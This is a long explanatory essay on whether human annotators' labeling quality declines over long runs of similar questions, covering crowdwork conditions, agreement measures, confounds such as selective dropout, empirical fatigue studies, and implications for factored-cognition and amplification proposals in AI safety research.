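# How the quality of human labelers' judgments changes over long runs of similar questions

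## Who answers many small questions, and why would their stamina matter?

Data labelers, or annotators, attach labels, scores or short answers to items such as sentences, photographs or recordings, mostly so that engineers can use the results to train or test a computer program. An item may take five seconds and usually looks much like the one before it, so one annotator can get through several hundred in a sitting and many thousands in a year. The evidence conflicts on whether the late answers in such a run are as good as the early ones. This matters to anyone who buys labels, and to a line of AI safety research that proposes to solve hard problems by splitting them into many small questions for people to answer.

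### Four hundred reviews in an hour

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman takes a job on a labeling website marking short product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. She earns a few cents for each page of ten reviews. She does forty pages at eight seconds a review, which takes a little under an hour. Each page is a microtask, a unit of work that takes seconds or minutes and needs little context, and her unbroken stretch of work is a session.

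One review on every page is a gold item, or attention check, which the employer already knows the answer to and has included to test the worker. According to the manual for GATE, a text-analysis toolkit from the University of Sheffield, each task at the labeling company Figure Eight held one gold item. The worker did not know which item it was, and if she got it wrong, the whole task did not count. Employers could also ignore all the answers from a worker who missed too many gold items.

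Gold items are good at catching people who have stopped trying, but much weaker at measuring a gentle decline in one person. If the woman picked labels at random, she would pass only about thirteen of the forty gold items, and the employer would notice quickly. But if she works honestly and tires, her accuracy might slip from 95% in the first half hour to 90% in the second. With twenty gold items in each half, her expected misses would go from one to two, and luck alone could easily produce that difference.

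Appen, which bought Figure Eight in 2019, lets a client run a job made up only of test questions, or one that combines the quiz with real work. An employer can also show gold items openly, as feedback. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested this with annotators who drew boxes around objects in pictures, and found that accuracy improved by 7% over the baseline.

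### Marketplaces, contractors and students

The woman in the example is a crowdworker, an annotator who finds work through an online marketplace. For two decades the best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005, once had more than 500,000 registered workers, and closed on 30 September 2026. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes it from the inside. Employers, called requesters, posted tasks, and approved workers took them, typically for low pay. Supervision was thin and could be harsh. Requesters sometimes rejected finished work in bulk, and faulty algorithms suspended accounts.

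Crowdworkers can stop after any item, but how free they are to do so in practice depends on their other ways of earning money. Amazon and its supporters said its crowdwork site was never meant to provide a full-time job, but Kauffman relied on it as one after an illness and writes of having had no meaningful choice. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study of Venezuelans who became some of the industry's most important data workers while their country's economy collapsed. People with few other ways to earn money have good reason to keep working when they are tired, and they probably supply a large share of the answers.

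Many crowdworkers have also done thousands of small tasks before they start a new job. Requesters often require a record of accepted work, commonly 5,000 tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that reaching this threshold takes more than two months of effort. The same study found that a lower threshold could still yield high-quality annotations on two language tasks, though the pattern varied with the task. A requester may therefore be wrong to assume that workers come to a job fresh.

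In managed contract labeling, a company recruits annotators for a client, gives them written guidelines, measures their output and commonly pays them by the hour. The volumes can be very large. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a system that writes autopsy reports, which requires people to first sort and annotate thousands of items. Pay varies widely. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports on underpaid Kenyan labelers who are fighting back through a Data Labelers Association. At the other end of the pay range are the laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, lists advertised rates as of 4 December 2026 for law, medicine and finance work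 open to US residents. They range from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the company.

Contractors who quit lose the contract, and taking a break may mean missing a target. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training among US workers' grievances.

Student annotation is an older, small-scale way of labeling data, and many academic datasets depend on it. A researcher hires a few students by the hour or offers them course credit, trains them in person, and meets them regularly to answer questions and settle hard cases. The students tend to work in batches over a term, so any decline in the quality of their labels would show more over weeks than within one long session.

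These differences affect what people do when they get tired or bored. A crowdworker with other options closes the browser tab, while a contractor or student is more likely to carry on, perhaps with less care, and their later answers end up in the data.

### Cutting a hard problem into small questions

The questions described so far are separate from one another, but factored cognition tries to solve one complex problem by splitting it into small questions, each answered by someone who sees little of the rest. Andreas Stuhlmüller gave an early and unusually clear account in a talk for the nonprofit Ought (2018). In his description, each question opens a workspace for one person, who can write notes, reply, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person with the same options, and a budget limits the size of the resulting tree of questions.

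Multiplication is the easiest case. Suppose that the question at the top is 37 × 24 and that nobody may do more than one easy step:

- What is 37 × 24? Ask for 37 × 20 and 37 × 4, then add: 740 + 148 = **888**.
  - What is 37 × 20? Ask for 37 × 2, then put a zero on the end: **740**.
    - What is 37 × 2? **74**.
  - What is 37 × 4? Ask for 30 × 4 and 7 × 4, then add: **148**.
    - What is 30 × 4? **120**.
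    - What is 7 × 4? **28**.

Six people answer six questions. The person who works out 7 × 4 doesn't know what the answer is for. If that person carelessly writes 24, the answer for 37 × 4 becomes 144 and the answer at the top becomes 884, even though the other five did their jobs correctly. Nobody higher up can spot the mistake without redoing the work or asking someone else to check it.

One person can multiply two numbers alone, but the hope is to split up questions that are too big for any one person in the same way. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a tree of questions for comparing two designs for a public transit system. The top question splits into usefulness, total cost and possible risks. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs such as disruption, and construction splits again into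 finding comparable projects and judging how this one differs. The people who combine the answers must also make value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. The top question has no answer key, so gold items can't be used to check its answer.

Stuhlmüller's reason for working this way is supervision. Developers usually train an AI system on results, and it is hard to tell from results alone what the system is trying to do. If people instead record their reasoning in small explicit steps, a model can learn to imitate the steps, and a bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller calls this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point. He also acknowledges that some problems might not split into small parts. Someone who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks building intuitions on easier ones,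 and it is unclear how a crowd of people with fifteen minutes each could replace that.

### Amplification, HCH and distillation

Amplification makes a person or model a stronger decision-maker by letting them hand subquestions to helpers and combine the answers. Ought's introductory page, *Factored Cognition*, explains this with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also get fifteen minutes each and are "just as capable and motivated as you are". If each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, 10,101 versions of you can put about 2,500 hours of thinking into one answer.

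If the process never stops, the result is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, and so on. No one could build it, but it serves to define what a person would conclude with practically unlimited help.

Even a modest version is expensive to build because each new layer multiplies the number of people needed. The proposed solution is distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the amplified system's answers directly. The model is fast, so it can serve as the helper in the next round, and the full tree never has to be built.

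Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training procedure. Call the human expert H and the model X.

1. H receives a question, asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer. The system stores every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from those records to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X as helpers, produces a large supply of questions and answers.
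4. X trains on that supply, and the cycle continues.

At the start, the model X answers at random, so the human H effectively works without help. X learns the simple answers that H can give alone. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns those too. The process repeats with progressively harder questions.

The procedure worked on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of examples to learn such tasks, while this method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. But H was a hand-written program in these experiments, and it could not get bored. A person taking one minute per call would have spent between 100 and 400 hours making very similar small decisions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls. They list it as an advantage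 that copies of X, unlike human colleagues, have no incentives or office politics to manage, but a real person serving as H would still have the ordinary problems of motivation.

### One person answering a thousand, or a thousand people answering one

"Many small questions for humans" can mean that one person answers a thousand questions or that a thousand people answer one each. The questions and the total time may be the same in both cases, but only the person answering a thousand questions faces a long run.

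Stuhlmüller describes a design that uses a thousand people, with a different person seeing each workspace and a time limit of about fifteen minutes. These rules were meant to stop anyone from building up knowledge that the record does not show, but they would also keep people from getting worn down. They let Ought model the human as a "stateless map", a function whose output depends only on what is on the screen. For simplicity, Stuhlmüller also pretends that all the humans are essentially identical, while admitting that this is obviously false.

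A stateless map leaves out fatigue and habit. Before Ought's project began, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) raised a related worry in a discussion about replacing a human overseer with predictions of what the overseer would say. He accepted one version of the argument only on certain conditions, among them that people behave the same whether or not they have really been through the previous 99 questions. But someone who has approved 99 requests in a row may look at the hundredth less closely, or may have learned what a suspicious one looks like.

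The arrangement with a thousand people is also hard to maintain. Every newcomer has to learn the instructions, and nobody benefits from practice, so a project with a limited budget will come to rely on a small group of regulars. By July 2018 Ought had run only informal experiments in which one user did everything, and it planned to have about five participants in its first tests with several users. If five people split a tree of 500 questions evenly, each answers 100. On an open marketplace, even a worker who answers only one question for a given project may have spent the whole morning answering questions for others.

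Long runs of similar questions are hard to avoid, and they could make judgments better or worse, since repetition gives people practice but also bores them. Factored cognition and amplification both treat human answers as reliable components that a designer can use thousands of times, but that reliability may decline over a long run.

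## How can a real decline be told from something that looks like one?

A graph of answer quality against the number of items completed can slope down for reasons other than annotator fatigue. It can also stay flat or rise while every annotator gets worse. Some of the confusion arises because studies measure "quality" in different ways.

### Four measurements of quality

Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that match a known correct answer. Label use is stable when a person keeps using the labels in the same way. A systematic change in label use is called drift, for example when the share of reviews marked neutral rises even though the reviews themselves haven't changed. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same item the same label, and self-agreement is how often one person gives an item the same label on a second occasion. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver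 Agreement by Transitivity*, cites an older distinction by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff between accuracy, reproducibility between people and stability within one person. Label shares are worth tracking separately because a project can calculate them from its logs without an answer key or repeated items.

Each of the four measures can change while the other three stay the same. Suppose two annotators sort product reviews into positive, negative and neutral, a hundred at a time. In each hundred, five reviews are sarcastic complaints that sound like praise, and five are sarcastic praise that sounds like complaints. If both annotators stop noticing sarcasm, their accuracy drops by ten percentage points, but the share of each label stays the same, the two still agree with each other, and each would give the same answers again next week.

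Suppose both annotators at first mark five neutral reviews as negative, and months later mark five negative reviews as neutral instead. They are 95% accurate and agree completely in both periods, yet the number of neutral labels has risen by ten. Agreement can also change while accuracy stays the same. Two people who each label 90 of the hundred reviews correctly agree on all hundred if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if their mistakes fall on different reviews. Likewise, one person who labels the hundred reviews twice, with 90% accuracy each time, can give the same label on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them.

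In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) cross agreement with others and agreement with oneself in a two-by-two table, and they expect few cases in which people agree with one another but not with themselves. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports something close to such a case. Two annotators rescored 250 texts, and their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more closely than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. Some of these texts had first scores more than 50 points apart, and a second score for such a text will usually be less extreme, so some of the rise in agreement between the annotators was to be expected. Still, self-agreement alone would have made both annotators look unreliable, when they may have been converging on a shared reading.

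Some tasks have no answer key to measure accuracy against. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each one with one of seven functions. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, using the same scheme. Chance-corrected agreement between rounds ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, and from 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The expert's judgments changed a great deal, but without an answer key nobody can tell whether the later ones were worse.

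### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who press keys at random will sometimes agree, and more often when there are fewer keys. The simplest correction assumes that a guesser picks each of the k labels equally often, which makes chance agreement 1/k:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two-person version, called S. The version for larger groups, Randolph's free-marginal kappa, uses the average agreement over all pairs of annotators. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from guessing. With three labels, 80% observed agreement gives a score of (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.70, while with two labels it gives only 0.60.

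The better-known Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label, so it can fall even when annotators agree as often as before. Suppose two annotators mark comments as hateful or not hateful and agree on 92 out of 100. If each calls half the comments hateful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each calls only five of the next 100 comments hateful, chance agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and the same 92 agreements give a kappa of 0.16.

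The free-marginal score is 0.84 both times, but it can also mislead, because two annotators who mark everything "not hateful" without reading get a perfect 1. Rising agreement late in a project can therefore be a bad sign. A corrected score is much easier to interpret alongside the raw agreement and the share of each label.

### Sessions, careers and calendars

"Over time" can also mean three different things. Annotators may get worse within a session as they tire or lose interest over minutes or hours, and a night's sleep may reverse the decline. They may also change over their whole time on a task, which can include months of practice and the formation of habits. Changes during the project, such as new staff, revised instructions, deadlines and holidays, affect veterans and newcomers on the same day.

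A study of one time scale can miss what happens on another. If a worker's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% during every session and recovers overnight, a graph of it over six months will be flat at about 92.5%. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found steady accuracy over months, but it plotted tasks as percentages of each worker's total, which could hide a decline within sessions.

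In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), agreement among three student annotators fell over seven batches. The students gained experience at the same pace, and some later batches coincided with their tests and deadlines, so the effects of experience and of the calendar are hard to separate.

### Who is still being counted

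Selective dropout is probably the most treacherous confound because it can reverse a trend. Imagine 100 workers, of whom 50 are 95% accurate and 50 are 75% accurate. The average is 85%. Over a long job every one of them gets three points worse, and 40 of the weaker workers leave. That leaves 50 people at 92% and 10 at 72%:

(50 × 92 + 10 × 72) / 60 = 88.7

The average rises by almost four points even though every worker became less accurate. If instead nobody's accuracy changes and 40 of the better workers leave for better-paid jobs, the average falls from 85% to 78.3%, which looks like severe fatigue.

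*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a case from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where the person asking can accept one answer as the best. Among sessions of equal length, each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. When sessions of all lengths were pooled, later answers were more likely to be accepted, which made it look as if people were warming up.

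People who write many answers in a sitting tend to write better ones from the start, and *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) shows how they come to dominate the average. The most common session contains a single answer, and each longer session length is about half as common as the one before. So with each successive answer, the largest and weakest remaining group drops out of the average. Labeling jobs can lose people in a similar way. In an experiment by Hata and colleagues, 200 of 267 workers stopped once their displayed score fell below the 96% they needed.

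Lerman recommends comparing sessions of equal length and running a shuffle test. In one version, the analyst shuffles the time gaps between a person's answers, so that session breaks fall in arbitrary places, and redraws the graph. A real effect of position should disappear. The upward trend on Stack Exchange survived the shuffling in the pooled data, which means the mix of people had produced it. The trend largely vanished when Lerman split the shuffled data by session length.

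Even sessions of equal length can mislead if people quit because of their results. If workers are right 90% of the time, never tire, and stop at their first mistake, every five-item session consists of four right answers followed by one wrong one, so accuracy seems to collapse at the end. The shuffle test would not detect this, because shuffling also breaks the link between the mistake and the decision to stop. Workers who can see their scores on gold items might well behave a little like this.

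New annotators also distort averages. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement on whether a text contained stigma fell to 39% in the third round of labeling, just after a new annotator had joined. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two who had stayed found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

### Changes in the items, the instructions and the answer key

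Accuracy can fall because the items get harder, even if the worker's judgment hasn't worsened. Suppose a worker always gets 95% of easy items right and 80% of hard ones. The worker will score 92% on a first batch of 100 items if 80 are easy, and 83% on a last batch if only 20 are. A project can create such an order unintentionally. In active learning, for example, a model selects the items whose labels would improve it most, and Beck (2023) warns in *Quality aspects of annotated data* that this could introduce unwanted order effects. Judgments can also depend on the preceding item. Beck describes an experiment in which annotators called a tweet hateful less often when it followed a more hateful one.

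Practice counteracts fatigue, and researchers often expect it to have the larger effect. *NaijaSenti* (2022), which describes a collection of Nigerian tweets, reports that agreement fell over thirty batches, despite the expectation that experience would improve the labels.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of practice more directly. Each of 25 people labeled 30 dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, then about 175 other dialogues, then the original 30 again, so that difficulty was the same both times. The second time, people took 5.86 minutes per text instead of 6.56 and felt more competent, though they also reported a heavier workload. Agreement between them barely changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327. Language models trained on the later labels were slightly better at spotting the techniques, which Markiewicz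 and colleagues took as a sign of higher quality.

That reading is less certain than it seems. The labels for testing the models came from the same annotators, so models trained on the later labels may have done better only because the annotators had settled into their habits by then. The organisers also held a session after the first 30 texts to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, so the annotators had more instruction as well as more practice when they produced the later labels.

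Improvements from revised guidelines can hide a decline in an annotator's work. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave a part unstated. During training, agreement among three annotators rose from 0.018 in the first set of texts to 0.454 in the third as the organisers tightened the guidelines. Yet one annotator's errors were particularly common towards the end of sets, which the organisers attributed to failing attention or overload.

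A worker's score can also change because the answer key has changed. Many projects have no known answers, so they score each worker against the majority. Suppose three workers label 100 reviews, including 20 mild complaints that count as negative under the guidelines. At first all three get everything right. Months later, two of them have drifted into calling mild complaints neutral. Those two still match the majority on every review, while the third, who hasn't changed, drops from 100% to 80%. If all three drift in the same way, they all keep perfect scores. A project can check for this by asking new people to judge old items. Hata and colleagues did this after six months, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

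### What each safeguard can establish

Giving each worker the items in their own random order separates the effect of position from that of difficulty. With enough workers, the items in 200th place are on average as hard as those in tenth place and come right after the same mix of items. A single random order shared by many workers does this less well. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, kept each tweet in the same place for all its annotators and acknowledge that this limits what they can infer about causes.

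Gold items spread throughout the run show whether accuracy itself has changed, provided that they look like the ordinary items and are about as hard. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate pairs of responses and included some identical pairs. Someone who spots these easy cases is paying attention, but may still have become careless about close ones.

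One worker's gold items are too few to detect a small decline, but a project can pool them across workers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% at the 5% significance level, the project needs about 1,050 gold answers from early in the run and as many from late in it, if the answers are independent. A hundred workers could supply these by each answering about eleven gold items early and eleven late.

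Repeated items measure self-agreement. If the repeat comes too soon, people may answer from memory, so Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks. But self-agreement tends to fall as the gap grows, and a difference between a worker's answers in the first and tenth weeks doesn't show which was better. For a fairer test, the project keeps the gaps equal. It repeats some items from the first hundred and some from the last hundred, each after two weeks, and checks whether workers change their answers more often on the late items.

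Some material already contains repeated items, so researchers don't have to add them to check for drift. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one annotator annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents so formulaic that the same phrases recurred weeks or months later. The annotator's decisions on the repeated phrases matched at least 99.3% of the time. Judgments of those phrases can therefore have drifted only slightly, although a mistake made every time would also count as a match.

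When labelers choose the better of two items, Amidei suggests looking for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. This check doesn't require a second round of labeling. But someone who guesses at random and can't declare ties will avoid a circle in three out of four triples on average, so it takes many triples to learn much about one labeler.

Statistical models can deal with part of the dropout problem by including a term for each worker:

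chance of a correct answer = worker's usual level + item's easiness + b × position

Here b is the average change per item within the same person. In the dropout example, fitting such a model would compare the remaining 60 workers with their own starting levels and show a three-point fall. Workers differ enough for this to matter. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), graders scored the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's self-agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the 95% confidence interval for one student's self-agreement ran from 0.46 to 0.68.

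Even with a worker term, if the people who tire fastest leave first, b will understate the decline an average worker would show over a long run. Because practice and fatigue both build up with position, b also gives only their combined effect.

### When a causal claim is justified

Logs from an ordinary project can show that answers got worse, but rarely why. To support a causal claim, the researcher usually has to assign something at random. If each worker gets the questions in a separate random order, worse answers later in the run are evidence that a question's position affected the answers, at least among workers who stayed to the end.

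To test the effect of a long run, a researcher could randomly assign some workers to answer 20 items and others 500, then give both groups the same block of gold items, with the instructions and answer key fixed in advance. The pay would have to be high enough for nearly everyone to finish, since unequal dropout would make the groups no longer comparable. A third group could do the 500 items with regular breaks. It would get the same practice as the group that worked straight through, so any difference between the two would come from the breaks.

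To study changes over months, a researcher can have labelers start on randomly chosen dates. Newcomers and veterans can then label the same items in the same week under the same instructions. Exams, holidays and new guidelines affect both groups at once, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects time on the task, as long as the researcher also accounts for the veterans who have already left.

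## Do answers get worse within a single session?

Answers change during a session, but usually only slightly. People who rate web pages give slightly higher ratings with each hour, and people who screen tweets may report slightly less hate speech towards the end of a batch. On tasks with an answer key, most workers seem to stay about as accurate for the first 15 minutes, while a few get much worse. There is little evidence about the third or fourth hour, although many full-time labelers work that long every day.

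### Search judges become more generous

Microsoft pays people to judge the results of its search engine, Bing. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed about 295,000 of these judgments. Judges read a search query and a web page and rated the page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted ratings as part of the same session if there was no gap longer than an hour between them. Judges received pages in random order from those available at the time, so pages late in a session should have been no better than early ones.

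Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, after adjusting for each judge's usual level. The gap between one score and the next shrank by 0.016 points per rating, and judges spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive page. Over 100 pages, these small changes would reduce the gap by 1.6 points and the time per page by 16 seconds.

Thomas and colleagues think mental fatigue is the most likely cause. Judges have to weigh several qualities of a page, such as its expertise and whether it suits the searcher's location, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check. Practice could also make people faster, but it would not obviously make them more generous. The screen layout may also have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

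The results show that ratings drifted and judges spent less time per page, but they can't show that the later ratings were less accurate, because none of these pages had a known correct score. If judges start the day too harsh, an hour's work might bring them closer to the right score.

The working conditions should have kept any decline small. Judges read tens of pages of guidelines, passed a qualifying test and faced continuing audits. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry. That seems plausible, though hourly pay also gives tired people a reason to keep working.

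A drift of a point an hour is tiny compared with the differences between judges, whose usual scores ranged from 7 to 79. It still matters to Microsoft because two versions of a search engine rarely differ by more than a few points. If judges rated one version at the start of a four-hour session and the other at the end, the drift alone could favour the second version by more than four points.

The time of day made a bigger difference than the length of the session. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it, with the lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher ones in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained when Thomas and colleagues allowed for different people working at different hours. A judge who works from eight until noon is working when scores tend to be high anyway, so some of the 1.09 points could be due to the time of day.

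Thomas and colleagues also modeled how the effect of session length varied by hour of the day. Scores rose most steeply over a session around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but at night they fell the longer people had been working. If tired judges simply settled for "good", scores should have risen at night too.

Events outside work may matter as much as either. In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality scores, which normally moves by about 0.1 points, dropped by almost 1.5 points almost overnight. The biggest changes came from countries where many people had just begun observing a religious festival. Scores returned to normal when Microsoft collected another set of labels. Thomas and colleagues can't confirm the cause, but suspect that some judges were tired or hungry.

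### Fifty tweets in a row

Beck and colleagues looked for similar changes over a much shorter run, using data from 908 crowdworkers who each judged 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In linear fits, annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive, from starting rates of roughly 31% and 59%. Hardly any annotations were missing, so selective dropout can't explain much of the change.

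A bigger problem is that everyone in a batch saw the tweets in the same order. With 60 batches, each position had only 60 different tweets, so the tweets near the end might have been milder by chance.

The published margins of error are calculated as if all 44,550 annotations were independent, so they understate how easily the random ordering of tweets could produce a difference by chance. Suppose the share of annotators who call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The random ordering alone would then give the difference between first and last place a 95% margin of about 3.6 points in either direction. The 2.8-point fall for hate speech would be within that margin, and the 4.5-point fall for offensive language would be just outside it.

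The annotators used five versions of the task, some with both questions on one screen and others with the questions separated. Beck and colleagues fitted a trend line for each of the two labels in each version. All ten lines sloped downwards, and five of the slopes were statistically significant. Every version used the same tweets in the same order, so the agreement among the lines is weaker evidence than it would be if the order had varied.

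Comparing two of the versions avoids the problem. In one, people judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. In the other, they did the two rounds in the opposite order. Both groups saw the same tweets, so if people report less as they tire, they should report each kind of language less often in the second round. The fitted lines imply that people found offensive language in about 54% of tweets when they looked for it second and 59% when they looked for it first. For hate speech the figures were 32% and 33%. Both differences are in the direction expected from fatigue, but the one for hate speech is very small. Answering one question about a tweet could also affect how people answer the other.

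### Do people drift towards the easiest answer?

The same habit could explain the results of both studies. A judge can rate a page "good" without looking for its faults, and an annotator can mark a tweet "not hateful" without identifying anything hateful in it. Someone who stopped looking carefully would probably give either answer more often.

Other studies also suggest that people put in less effort as they go on. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdworkers who checked whether statements were true, found that they spent much less time on the last statements in a task than on the first. They also ran fewer web searches on later statements, though still more than one per statement on average. Fewer searches are better evidence of reduced effort than faster answers are, although experienced workers may also need fewer attempts to find a useful page. Two of the three students whom Abdulmumin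 and colleagues studied gave longer and longer runs of the same label in later batches.

However, a person's standards can shift without any loss of effort. A rude tweet may seem mild after forty others. Familiarity can have a similar effect. Bing's judges gave a website about half a point more each time they saw it again. Familiarity can't explain much of the rise in scores within sessions, though, because how often a judge had already seen a site was almost unrelated to how long they had been working.

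An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing which answer is easiest. Half the annotators would see "hateful" already selected on the form, and the other half would see "not hateful". Each group should drift towards its preselected answer if people are saving effort, but both should drift towards "not hateful" if people are getting used to rude language. Psychologists still dispute how mental fatigue works and how much it impairs performance, so a general theory is unlikely to settle which explanation is right.

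### Two hundred photographs with an answer key

CIFAR-10H is a large set of human labels for photographs whose correct categories are known. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 workers on Mechanical Turk to sort 200 tiny photographs each into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The job took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50. Each worker saw equally many photographs from every category, so choosing the same label every time would have been right only a tenth of the time. An obvious image appeared after every 20 photographs as an attention check.

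*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for eighteen workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

Most of the 18 declines were probably real, though some could be luck. If every worker had a constant 94.9% chance of being right, a fall of more than ten points would happen to about one worker in 2,200, or roughly one person in this group. But workers differ, and less accurate people's scores vary more. If one worker in twenty were only 80% accurate and the rest 95.7% accurate, the average would be the same and chance would produce about five such falls.

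Mou and colleagues don't report how many people improved, so their count doesn't show whether workers got worse overall. Even if nobody's ability changed, about 1,100 of the 2,571 would score higher in the second half by chance, about 1,100 would score lower, and the rest would tie. Large improvements would be as common as large falls. The raw data include the order of every worker's answers, so it would be easy to count the improvements and compare them with the falls.

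The number of large falls does put a rough limit on the average decline. If every worker had become three points less accurate, about 25 of them would have fallen by more than ten points because of chance variation. Only 18 did, and some of those were answering almost at random for most of the session. The average worker therefore probably lost less than three points, and may have lost nothing.

The individual records look more like lapses of attention than a gradual decline. One worker labeled about 120 photographs almost perfectly and then became much less accurate. Another worker's accuracy fell to about 15% around the hundredth photograph, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and recovered about 20 photographs later. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so the photographs didn't cause the drops.

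That second worker's lapse lasted perhaps a minute and a half. Attention checks came once every 20 photographs, so the lapse would have covered only about one, and the worker passed nine out of ten. The lapse counted as a decline because it fell just after the halfway point. If it had come 20 photographs earlier, the worker would have appeared to improve.

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, report no major fatigue effect in a similar task. Thirty workers each identified the breeds of 250 dogs, seeing each picture for 0.1 to 2.5 seconds. All had first passed a test requiring 27 correct answers out of 30. But the conclusion about fatigue is based on graphs of only 15 of these workers, plus five from CIFAR-10H, and two people in the group with the shortest viewing time got worse at around the same point. A study of this size could easily miss an average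 fall of two or three points.

### Warming up

People also improve with practice during a session. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite three earlier studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end. In their own study, 44 students in Germany and Turkey labeled tweets about a US presidential debate. The time per tweet dropped quickly over roughly the first 25 tweets and then leveled off.

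Räbiger and colleagues had no answer key, so they trained small computer models on some of each student's labels and checked how well the models predicted that student's other labels. Among tweets 26 to 50, models trained on easy tweets usually did better than models trained on difficult ones, but among the first 25 there was no clear difference. The researchers suggest that the early labels were too noisy for a difference to show. The evidence is indirect, and the experiment was small.

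To avoid fatigue, they ignored everything after the fiftieth tweet. But Beck and colleagues suspect that fatigue or boredom set in within their 50 tweets. Both could be right, because annotators might apply the labels more consistently while also becoming less willing to call something offensive.

In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), 20 people tried to tell photographs of real people from AI-generated faces. Thirteen were more accurate in the second half and seven were less. If improvement and decline were equally likely, there would be about a 13% chance of 13 or more people improving, so this is weak evidence of learning. The researchers also told everyone their score at the halfway point, which may have helped or motivated them.

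All 20 people were faster in the second half. The study attributes the extra speed to fatigue and the better accuracy to familiarity with the task, but familiarity could easily explain both. People can speed up because they have become skilled or because they have become careless, so faster answers alone are weak evidence of either.

### After several hours

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 94 annotators at the annotation company Quality Match who worked for hours at a time. They answered more than a million questions about objects in street scenes, such as whether a cropped picture showed a human being, and took an average of 0.91 seconds per question. Several people answered each question, and the study counted an answer as a disagreement if it differed from the majority or was "can't solve". This happened 4.17% of the time.

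They then estimated how disagreement changed with the hours a person had been working without a ten-minute break. Their fullest model allowed for differences between annotators, pictures, questions and days. It predicts the odds of disagreeing, meaning the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing. For someone who has worked for t hours, the estimates imply:

change in log odds = −0.61t + 0.19t²

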